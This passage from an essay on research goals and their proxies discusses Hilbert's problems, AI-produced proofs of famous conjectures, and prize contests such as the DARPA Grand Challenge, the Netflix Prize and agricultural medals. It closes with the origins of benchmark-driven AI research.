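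Hilbert's 12th problem asks for a generalization of a theorem about extensions of the rational numbers, which number theorists form by adding roots of equations. The theorem, named after Leopold Kronecker, gives an explicit recipe for one important class of these, the abelian extensions, because each of them lies inside a system built by adding values of the function e^(2πiz) at rational z. Hilbert wanted functions that would do the same job for number systems other than the rationals. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) reports that his statement contained mistakes that probably delayed progress, and that the problem is still unresolved. But it also credits the problem with giving rise to class field theory, which describes the abelian extensions of a number system using information within the system itself.

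Mathematicians made little progress on the 12th problem as stated, but their work on it transferred well to other problems. Some of the credit may belong to Hilbert's earlier papers, since he had already proposed parts of class field theory in the 1890s. The mistakes in the problem's statement are a reason to let people revise a problem, as number theorists did here when they proved what they could instead of what Hilbert had asked for.

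Nobody can finish Hilbert's 4th and 23rd problems. The 4th asks about geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points but some of Euclid's other assumptions fail. Mathematicians have solved certain versions of it, but many consider the original too vague to have a definite answer. The 23rd asks for the "further development of the methods of the calculus of variations", the branch of mathematics that looks for the best curve or surface for some purpose, such as the slope that gets a marble to the bottom in the least time. Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert did not urge the same for every branch of mathematics. By the definitions used here, the 23rd is closer to a framing than to an organizing problem. The calculus of variations flourished in the following decades, partly through Hilbert's own work, but the problem includes no test for judging whether that work succeeded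 or failed.

The Simons Foundation reviewed all 23 of Hilbert's problems in June 2026. Its count is now out of date for the 8th problem, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge proved the hypothesis with AI in November. The 8th problem also includes other questions about prime numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so its status changes from "unresolved" to "resolved for some cases".

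| Status | Problems, June 2026 | Count, June 2026 | Count after the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 | 7 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | 5 | 6 |
| Complicated | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | 7 | 7 |
| Too vague | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | 3 | 2 |

*David Hilbert's 23 Fundamental Problems* lists ten problems as having generally accepted solutions, including the 11th and 13th, which the Simons Foundation considers resolved only for some cases. Accepted verdicts can also change. Mathematicians believed for about eighty years that Josip Plemelj had solved the 21st problem in 1908, until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample. Work on a problem can also continue after a correct solution. At a 1974 symposium on Hilbert's problems, Lipman Bers observed that each generation of mathematicians "rethinks and reworks solutions discovered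 by their predecessors".

### Whether the list caused the work

Many of the problems were well known before Hilbert chose them. The Riemann hypothesis was four decades old, and Georg Cantor had raised the question behind the 1st problem, on the sizes of infinite sets, in the 1870s. Others grew out of Hilbert's own research. The 14th, for example, extended his results on algebraic invariants from the early 1890s. A mathematician might therefore have taken up one of these problems in 1910 without having seen the list.

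If the list had an effect of its own, prestige was probably the main reason. Grattan-Guinness writes that even partly solving a problem on it brought a mathematician much prestige, and that studying the problems became a specialty in the Soviet Union. Kitcher's model assumes this kind of reward, and a numbered list makes it easy for outsiders to see who has earned it.

Some eminent mathematicians doubted that the list mattered so much. *The Sayings of the Fathers*, a book review, quotes Michael Atiyah's opinion that Hilbert's own work "had much more influence". Vladimir Arnold made his name as a student by helping to solve the 13th problem, but he thought that Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl had influenced mathematics much more deeply. Hilbert himself showed restraint in suggesting the problems to his students, according to a reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America.

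The problems and fields Hilbert left off his list provide a rough comparison. Fermat's Last Theorem was not on it, but continued to attract mathematicians until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Functional analysis, statistics and matrix theory were also absent and grew into large fields. Problems and fields could therefore prosper without Hilbert's endorsement, though the list may still have drawn more attention to the problems on it.

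A better test would compare the number of papers on Hilbert's listed problems, before and after 1900, with the number on similar problems he omitted. Even a sharp rise for the listed problems would not prove that the list caused it, because Hilbert was one of the best judges of mathematics of his time and may have chosen problems that were about to become productive anyway.

### The Millennium problems and the Langlands program

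In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, published seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. Experts wrote an official description of every problem, and the institute has detailed rules for deciding when one has been solved. The Scientific American essay likens Hilbert's list, by comparison, to a last-minute term paper. It then qualifies that criticism, because some of Hilbert's messier problems led mathematicians to work out what the right questions were. Such problems are impractical for a prize, since nobody could say when a goal like the further development of the calculus of variations had been met.

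For two decades, the Poincaré conjecture, which characterizes the three-dimensional sphere, was the only Millennium problem that had been solved. Grigori Perelman proved it in papers posted in 2002 and 2003, then refused the million-dollar prize. This one case is weak evidence about the effect of the prizes, and Perelman was presumably not working for the money.

The Langlands program has organized a large part of number theory without a list or an end point. It began in 1967 with a letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil. Langlands proposed that the symmetries among the roots of polynomial equations correspond to automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions from analysis, a distant part of mathematics. Class field theory is the simplest case of this correspondence, so the program in a sense descends from the work around Hilbert's 9th and 12th problems.

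The Langlands program is a framing that contains many precise conjectures, and mathematicians can prove one without completing the whole. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing part of the correspondence for certain curves. In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and colleagues proved a geometric version of the correspondence, and work on the rest continued. Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on an early look, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program. If this impression holds up, work on a broad framing with no single solution produced the tools for settling a specific, famous problem.

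The program probably avoids the fate of the 23rd problem because it generates statements that someone can prove or refute. Work on it also continues after each success, since each proved case makes others look more plausible and suggests how to attack them. However, nobody knows how many other ambitious frameworks from the 1960s have been forgotten.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

A single conjecture can also organize a field long before anyone proves it. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns networks in which every node must receive one of k colors. Each link between two nodes has a rule that pairs off the colors, so that a color at one end permits exactly one color at the other. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by picking a color for one node, following the links to determine the rest, and trying another color for the first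 node if this fails.

According to the conjecture, the task becomes extremely hard if a few rules must be broken. More exactly, for any small number ε there is a number of colors k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some coloring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from networks where no coloring satisfies more than ε. NP-hard means an efficient method for this task would yield efficient methods for a large class of problems that most experts believe have none.

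Researchers took up the Unique Games Conjecture because so much follows from it. In the Max-Cut problem, for example, the goal is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson had found an efficient method that always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. Khot and others showed that if the conjecture is true, doing any better is NP-hard. Theorists later extended this result to a wide range of optimization problems, for which the conjecture implies that one standard technique, semidefinite programming, is already the best possible. Theorists could therefore use the conjecture to explain why their methods for many different problems had stopped improving, and they did useful work with it for years without knowing whether it was true.

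Predictions of when someone would prove the Unique Games Conjecture were poor. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting in 2006 that a proof would come by 2011. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof on October 6, among hundreds of other results, after rumors had sent some of the leading experts hurrying to publish their own.

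In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help. She still identified its central idea, a strange recursive code unlike those that human researchers had tried, and expected to learn a lot from it. She also noticed that OpenAI had proved the main consequences for Max-Cut and related problems without using the conjecture.

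On the day of the proof, researchers who had relied on the conjecture could, without reading the proof, drop the "if" from every theorem of the form "if the conjecture is true, then this problem is hard". People who hoped that a proof would explain *why* these problems are hard had to wait. On October 7, one day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the newly released proofs yet. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening accounts in time. His co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, had already asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and received one.

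### When an answer is not yet an explanation

The Navier–Stokes problem is a harder test, because very little depended on the yes-or-no answer by itself. The equations describe how fluids such as water flow. The Clay Institute asks, roughly, whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

The problem was valuable mainly for the mathematics that people would have to invent to solve it. On September 3, 2026, five days before OpenAI announced a solution, Tao (2026) explained that the problem was not important for its direct use in physics. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, and a proof either way would not radically change their work. Experts also widely expected blowup already, as he noted in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the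 incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026). Tao worried that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result on September 8. The proof showed that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem statement accepts as a solution. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger result, also made with heavy use of AI, in which the flow blows up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

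Neither Navier–Stokes result answers every question mathematicians had about these equations. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: flows always stay smooth, they blow up but still have only one possible continuation, or they blow up and then have several. The Clay problem separates the first from the other two. A different question, associated with the Russian mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya, is whether the equations determine a single future. Blowup rules out the first possibility but leaves this question open, so someone who shared her priorities would consider the problem only partly solved.

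The November results also differ in how well people understand them. Tao lists them from most to least "digested" by mathematicians. The Euler proof comes first because the three authors wrote it up for human readers. The overall strategy for Navier–Stokes is clear, which is to construct by computer an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies near it. But the paper still needs proper rewriting. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only as computer code.

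A result can move up this order quickly when a person explains it. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for several fluid equations with an outside force, building on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone. One starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples in one place. The existing flow amplifies each set of ripples exponentially, so that they dominate the motion by the time the next set is added. Other mathematicians can try this idea on other equations, which they couldn't do if they knew only that a flow blows up.

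De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an *intelligible* one, which people can understand and use. In the past a proof was usually both, because nobody could write a very long valid proof without first understanding its main ideas. A valid proof was therefore a reliable proxy for understanding as long as people had to produce it. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible, so a valid proof, like the flood teams' scores, is no longer a reliable proxy for the goal.

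In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians should judge their work by how much it helps people understand mathematics, not by how many theorems they prove. One of his examples was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof reflected a wish for understanding more than any doubt that the theorem was true.

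Thurston's other evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, most people had left the subject, and some were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He blamed the way he had written up his results, which made them hard for newcomers to learn from, rather than a lack of interesting questions. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking than into proving everything first, and that field grew. This is one person's recollection, and other things may have drawn people away from foliations. But if he was right, solving a field's main problems too fast, in papers that are too hard to learn from, can stop people from taking up the field's problems, which is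 what made those problems valuable.

His second approach also had a drawback. De Toffoli and Duede recall that in 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticized Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces because the proofs were incomplete. They argued that a great insight without a full proof could become a roadblock for others, who could not safely build on the result until someone filled the gaps and would get little credit for filling them.

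The Riemann hypothesis had both kinds of value. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is true, and a checked proof turns those consequences into theorems at once. But Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). If Alpöge's proof contains either, it will be hard to find, because his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*) and he called it unreadable. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they can compare what they learn from the two proofs.

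In one case, an AI answer has already led people to further results. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions, most of them much narrower than Hilbert's. In 1946 he made a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, using ideas from a distant part of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. This case may differ from the Riemann proof only in length, since experts could read the argument and see what to change.

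Two proofs from November 2026 will test Hilbert's advice about easier problems. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists have regarded a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, VP ≠ VNP, as a warm-up for the Millennium problem P versus NP. It compares two similar-looking formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that no such circuits exist for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits for the permanent of an n × n table must grow at least as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which is faster than any power of n but far slower than the roughly 2ⁿ of the best known circuits. The conjecture was a good proxy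 if the techniques in these proofs help someone settle P versus NP, rather than working only for the permanent.

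## Prize competitions and grand challenges, from case records to statistical studies

An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever first, or best, meets a stated target. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions held up part of his money until 1773. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, point out that the economic theory of prizes is based on a few stories like this one. Some later organizers kept much fuller records, and a few awarded enough prizes for economists to analyze them statistically.

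### The DARPA Grand Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had long scored its speech recognition contractors against one another, but its first big public prize was for driverless vehicles. The race, held on March 13, 2004, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, in under ten hours, with no one aboard and no remote control. Fifteen vehicles started. One hit a fence, another backed up when it encountered sagebrush, and the one that went farthest covered about 7 miles.

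DARPA kept the money and doubled the prize for a second race on October 8, 2005. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that five of the 23 vehicles finished the new 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit, and that all but one of the 23 got farther than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford University's entry, a modified Volkswagen named Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle.

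DARPA had expected perhaps half a dozen teams for the first race and received 106 applications. For the second it received 195, of which 160 came from new teams, so most of the original applicants did not return. The 43 teams that reached the semifinals had more than 1,000 members. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the event and $2 million on the prize, or less than $10,000 per member of those teams. It could spend so little because the rules barred teams from charging their costs to a government contract, so members volunteered their time and found sponsors such as Volkswagen and General Motors.

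Several features of the contest's design kept the test close to the goal. Engineers can spend years improving a laser scanner or a route planner without learning whether a vehicle built from them can drive. DARPA scored only the whole vehicle, at realistic speeds, so a team with the best sensors but unreliable software would lose. DARPA concluded that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish and that the contest was mostly about software.

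DARPA also closed the surrounding area to the teams at the end of July and withheld the exact route until two hours before the start. Teams therefore could not tune their software to particular bends the way the flood forecasters in the earlier example tuned theirs to the dam. The precaution was imperfect, because Carnegie Mellon University's team used the two hours to have a roomful of people plan speeds along the route from maps and aerial images, which an army would not want to do before each supply run.

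To choose the finalists, DARPA used a series of cheaper tests. It asked for a five-minute video, then sent staff to watch 118 vehicles drive a 200-meter course, and finally brought 43 teams to a speedway in California. The 2.5-mile course there included a narrow gate, a steep hill and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite navigation signals. DARPA reported that results at each stage correlated well with results in the desert, but it published no correlation coefficients. One exception was Mojavaton, which completed the speedway course but drove only 23 miles in the race.

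DARPA checked that results on its quick tests predicted results on the slow one, which many contest organizers never do. But this check did not show whether success in the race predicted usefulness in a war.

Every semifinalist in the Grand Challenge had to write a technical paper about its vehicle, and DARPA published them all, so other people could learn from the teams that lost. In Kitcher's model, by contrast, a failed approach has no value beyond the chance it had of succeeding.

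### From the desert to driverless taxis

DARPA had picked the 2005 course to resemble a military supply route, but it had no other moving traffic and no pedestrians. The report to Congress acknowledged that driving safely in places such as cities remained a challenge. DARPA therefore changed the problem for the 2007 Urban Challenge, in which vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules among other moving cars in a mock city in Victorville. DARPA's retrospective *The DARPA Grand Challenge: Ten Years Later* (2014) reports that 6 of 11 teams completed the course and that Carnegie Mellon's team won the $2 million prize.

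Google began a self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired other veterans of the races. The project became the company Waymo, which by 2026 was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Although the cars still keep to areas that the company has mapped and tested, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck, they can do driving that no vehicle could do in 2004.

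Some hardware took the same path. In 2005 Team DAD, a small team from Morgan Hill, California, entered a truck with a spinning 64-laser scanner that scanned in every direction. The truck stopped after 26 miles and finished twelfth, but the team may well have done more for driverless taxis than most of the teams that beat it. Its leaders ran a company called Velodyne, which sold improved scanners to most of the teams that finished the Urban Challenge, and Google's early cars also carried one.

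It is harder to say how much of this the races caused, because engineers had already worked on the problem for decades. Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich had vans steering themselves on empty roads in the 1980s and in highway traffic by the mid-1990s. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while a person worked the pedals. DARPA had also paid for research on autonomous vehicles since the 1980s, so the strongest entrants built on earlier work.

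The $10 million that DARPA spent in 2005 seems to be a small part of what produced today's driverless cars. Far more money came later, including over $10 billion that General Motors spent on its driverless taxi company, Cruise, before giving up on taxis in December 2024. The methods that today's cars use to recognize pedestrians come largely from advances in machine learning after 2012, to which the races contributed little.

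The best evidence that the races had an effect of their own is the speed of progress between the first two. In 19 months the best vehicle went from covering 5% of the course to finishing it, and neither computers nor sensors improved nearly enough in that time to explain the difference. Part of the gain was probably debugging, since many vehicles in 2004 failed for trivial reasons, but teams debugged because they had another race to prepare for. The races also introduced people to one another whom Google later hired, and showed skeptical engineers that driverless vehicles could work. They may have brought driverless taxis forward by some years. Ten years after the first race, DARPA conceded that the effects of its challenges are not easy to quantify.

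The race's official goal was military, though. In the defense authorization act for 2001, Congress had set the armed forces the goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and DARPA cited that goal when it launched the race. The armed forces came nowhere near it, although in 2014 DARPA could point to vehicles in development for the Marine Corps, such as a descendant of the truck that finished fifth in 2005. In 2009 the Pentagon had canceled Future Combat Systems, the program that was supposed to absorb much of the new technology.

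The race was only a loose proxy for this aim. Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", but the rules of the race forbade remote control. The course resembled a supply run, whereas a combat vehicle also has to fight and survive jamming, and somebody has to be responsible for what it shoots at. A team could solve DARPA's problem completely without addressing any of those requirements. Taxi companies needed much less beyond what the Urban Challenge had tested, and they had a large market to pay for the rest.

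### The Robotics Challenge and the Netflix Prize

The later DARPA Robotics Challenge had many of the same good features but has so far achieved less. It followed the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima and called for robots that could help in disasters. DARPA paid some of the teams and lent several of them a humanoid robot. It also made the finals harder after teams performed well in the December 2013 trials. At the finals in June 2015, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a small vehicle, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Human operators guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable.

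Three of 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, had wheels at its knees so that it could kneel and roll across flat floors instead of walking. This was fair and sensible because DARPA was scoring tasks, not walking, but a collapsed building has few flat floors. More than a decade later, rescuers still mostly send small tracked robots and drones into dangerous places. Scoring whole systems did not guarantee that the results would carry over to real disasters. Disasters are rare and rescue services are poor customers, so no company had much reason to spend billions turning contest robots into usable machines.

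The Netflix Prize scored only one part of a recommendation system, its predictions of ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. Entrants received 100 million past ratings and had to predict others that Netflix kept hidden. The measure was the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, on a scale of one to five stars. Cinematch scored about 0.95, so the target was about 0.857.

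The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that 40,000 teams from 186 countries took part in the Netflix Prize, though only 5,169 submitted an entry. In *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010), published in Caltech's alumni magazine, Engineering & Science, a teacher of machine learning called the size of the dataset more important than the size of the prize, because researchers usually had to make do with far less data. This makes it hard to attribute the turnout to the prize itself. Netflix might have attracted many of the same people by publishing the ratings without a contest.

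Entrants made clear progress on the stated problem, but further gains took steadily more work. According to *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's 2013 account from inside Netflix, the leading team after one year had put in over 2,000 hours and combined 107 algorithms for an improvement of 8.43%. Netflix found that a simple blend of the best two reached an error of 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5%, so the other 105 algorithms added about one percentage point. The 2009 winners blended hundreds of models to get just past 10%. A rival team matched their score but won nothing because it submitted 20 minutes later.

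Some of that last effort may have gone into trying to predict noise. People do not rate the same film consistently, which limits how accurately any method can predict their ratings, and Amatriain believes this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold.

Netflix adopted the best two algorithms after its engineers had adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to incorporate new ones. It did not adopt the full winning system because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. Amatriain calls the error measure a "proxy question" that Netflix chose because it was easier to evaluate than the quality of its recommendations. Work on the proxy transferred well in the first year but poorly in the last two, much as in the earlier calculation, where each step on a proxy yields less real progress than the one before.

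Netflix's goal had also changed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that star ratings mattered when Netflix mailed DVDs, partly because a rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film. Once people streamed films, Netflix could see what they watched, when, and where they stopped. It began to judge new algorithms by testing them on some members and comparing how many kept their subscriptions. The two prize algorithms were still predicting ratings in 2015, but predicted ratings had become one of many inputs to its recommendations. Netflix planned a second contest with more detailed customer data but canceled it in 2010 over privacy concerns, so it never revised the problem as DARPA had done.

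### A century of agricultural prizes

Famous contests such as these are a small and unrepresentative sample. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied every competition they could document from the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. At 98 shows, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements for prizes, and the Society made 1,986 awards.

The Society's tests resembled DARPA's in some ways. The Society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted, and its engineers tried the machines out in practice, running harvesters on a working farm and using an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plow. The judges withheld a prize if no entry was good enough. In 1877 they did not award the gold medal offered for a machine that would bind cut grain into sheaves, and a year later they gave it to Cyrus McCormick for his improved version.

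Brunt and colleagues sorted the entries, along with British patents from the same century, into 12 types of technology. They then tested whether a type drew more entries and patents in years when the Society offered more prizes for it, after allowing for nationwide fluctuations and each type's own trend. Such a link could also arise if the Society offered prizes for whatever was already booming. Between 1856 and 1872, however, it rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a three-year cycle set in advance, so these prizes could not follow the booms.

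Prizes fairly clearly attracted more entries. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money for a type of machine was associated with about 7% more entries, and each additional medal with about 12% more. In the rotation years, a gold medal more than doubled the number of entries, although this estimate was weaker in one version of the analysis that also controlled for cash prizes. On average, a prize was worth only about a third of the price at which the winner sold a single machine, so inventors were evidently not competing for the cash. Winning was good advertising, and the Society's approval helped inventors find buyers.

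The evidence that prizes increased patents, a rough measure of progress, is weaker. Brunt and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only for the rotation years, not for the full century or for 1853 to 1880. In the rotation years, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents, and with 18% more of the patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee. Doubling the cash raised patents by less than 1%.

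Brunt and colleagues trust the rotation years most because the Society could not then direct prizes to booming fields. In the other years it could, which should have made prizes look more effective, so the lack of an effect in those years needs another explanation. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the fixed cycle gave inventors longer notice. Another possibility is that the result is fragile, since the Society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years of the data. If longer notice explains the difference, organizers should care more about publishing a reliable schedule than about the size of the prize.

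Some inventors may simply have switched from one kind of machine to another. Of 454 people who entered at least twice in the rotation years, 95 changed machine type, but prizes did not detectably raise the odds of changing. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prizes what farmers needed. Brunt and colleagues concluded in their 2011 working paper that switching could not explain the boost to innovation, but in the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they attributed part of the boost to switching. Inventors may also have held back a finished machine until its type came up in the rotation, which would exaggerate the measured effect of the prizes.

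The study does not measure whether the prizes helped make farms more productive, which was the Society's goal. That would require comparing harvests or labor costs. Brunt and colleagues offer only contemporary testimony, such as a remark in *Scientific American* in 1874 that the Society's yearly tests had brought an extraordinary improvement in steam engines.

The Royal Society of Arts has a less favorable record. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand of its prizes between 1750 and 1850 and reports that inventors with something valuable to sell typically took out a patent and ignored the prizes. The two findings are compatible because the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize, whereas the Royal Society of Arts at first refused prizes to patented inventions. If the inventors with the best prospects must give something up to compete for a prize, it will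 tend to attract those with weaker prospects.

### How many competitors a problem can use

Adding entrants to a contest can help or hinder progress. Each entrant has less chance of winning and may not try as hard, but it becomes more likely that someone will find an unusually good solution. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a company that ran regular programming contests. Entrants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems, and an automatic test suite scored them. TopCoder divided several hundred people into "rooms" of up to 20, and those in the same room competed directly with one another.

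Many rooms received the same problems, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare performance on the same problem across rooms with different numbers of competitors. Almost all rooms had 15 to 20 people, and the number varied mainly because entrants did not divide evenly into groups of 20 and some did not show up. TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random from 2004, and the researchers adjusted for the skill ratings of those present in all years. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations from 2001 to 2007.

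The average score was 283, and each additional rival lowered it by about 5 points but hardly changed the top score in the room. The effect differed, however, between two kinds of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single domain, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard method of solution. In one of these, entrants had to work out how far a stack of playing cards can overhang a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several domains and had no standard method. One required entrants to calculate the chance that a basketball team gets the ball to a good position and scores, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

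| Change in score for each additional rival | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from a single domain | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems from several domains | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding competitors made even the best result worse on routine problems, but improved it slightly on problems where nobody knew the right approach, and where competitors discouraged one another less. This is consistent with Kitcher's argument for having several approaches at once, and it suggests that a crowd is more useful on a hard, open question than on an easy stand-in for it. Average scores also fell as competitors were added in contests without cash prizes, where people competed for rank and reputation.

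The study measures progress on the stated problem well, because its comparison between rooms is close to an experiment. It cannot show how to attract people, since everyone in it had already signed up. TopCoder invented the problems as exercises, so there was no further goal to which solutions could transfer. Also, 75 minutes of programming is very different from a research problem that takes ten years, during which discouraged people leave rather than just try less hard.

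### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Many hard problems need specialists who are already busy with something else. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, sometimes sets aside money for a topic it chooses and invites scientists to apply. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The data include 453 invitations from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. For each one, Myers looked at how closely the topic resembled a scientist's earlier work and whether that scientist applied.

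The closeness of a scientist's work to the topic affected applications far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets drew only modestly more applicants. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The final paper's abstract gives no figure, only the phrase "a substantial amount of funding".

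These measurements of uptake are more informative than a count of entries because they show how far people moved. Myers also has some evidence on progress. In the draft, directed and undirected research came out about even in costs and benefits. The final paper is more favorable to directed research, because more productive scientists applied for the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the additional cost. This difference in who applied does not prove that a scientist does better work after changing topic. Myers did not study whether the targeted research helped patients.

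NIH and DARPA were drawing on different people, which explains why Myers's results look so different from the Grand Challenge, where DARPA attracted over a thousand people for less than $10,000 each. NIH was trying to move established scientists, who would have had to stop using expertise they already had. DARPA mostly attracted people who had little to give up or already worked close to the topic, such as students, hobbyists, roboticists and a truck manufacturer, and their sponsors and employers paid much of the costs. The agricultural society's medals probably worked for a similar reason, since a plow maker could enter a better plow without becoming a different kind of engineer. A cheap prize can therefore attract many entrants while drawing few specialists away from their existing work. Whether that matters depends on whether newcomers can solve the problem, as they largely could in DARPA's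 desert race.

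## How benchmarks redirected machine learning research

Nearly two decades before the desert race, DARPA began a program that did change what established specialists worked on. It paid teams to build speech recognition systems and tested all the systems on the same recordings. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this method of testing from the 1980s to the AI of 2021. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who set up the first tests and researchers who competed in them, and read archives and old conference papers. They also estimated how fast publication on five approaches to AI grew, using about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They conclude that scored tests rescued the field and later helped narrow it to a single approach.

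### AI before shared tests

The researchers who founded AI at a 1956 Dartmouth College workshop never agreed on what they were trying to build. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted programs that think as people do. John McCarthy wanted programs that reason by formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to arise from many limited modules working together. A program that impressed one camp proved little to another, because they disagreed on whether a good theory should resemble the mind, resemble the brain or be mathematically rigorous.

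Computers were also too weak for realistic tasks, so researchers demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as moving disks between pegs or stacking blocks in a simulated world. They assumed that methods that worked on these would work on harder problems, but they rarely did. If each step offers ten choices, a program that tries every sequence must consider 100,000 for a five-step problem and 10 billion for a ten-step one. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, called the belief that toy problems lead to general intelligence "the fallacy of the first step".

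Funders had no better way to judge progress. DARPA gave large grants to a few eminent people and let them choose their own projects. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its managers in the 1980s judged the work partly by how nervous speakers looked at meetings. In the late 1980s, companies discovered that expert systems, which apply if-then rules collected from specialists, failed outside narrow areas. Much of the money for AI then disappeared.

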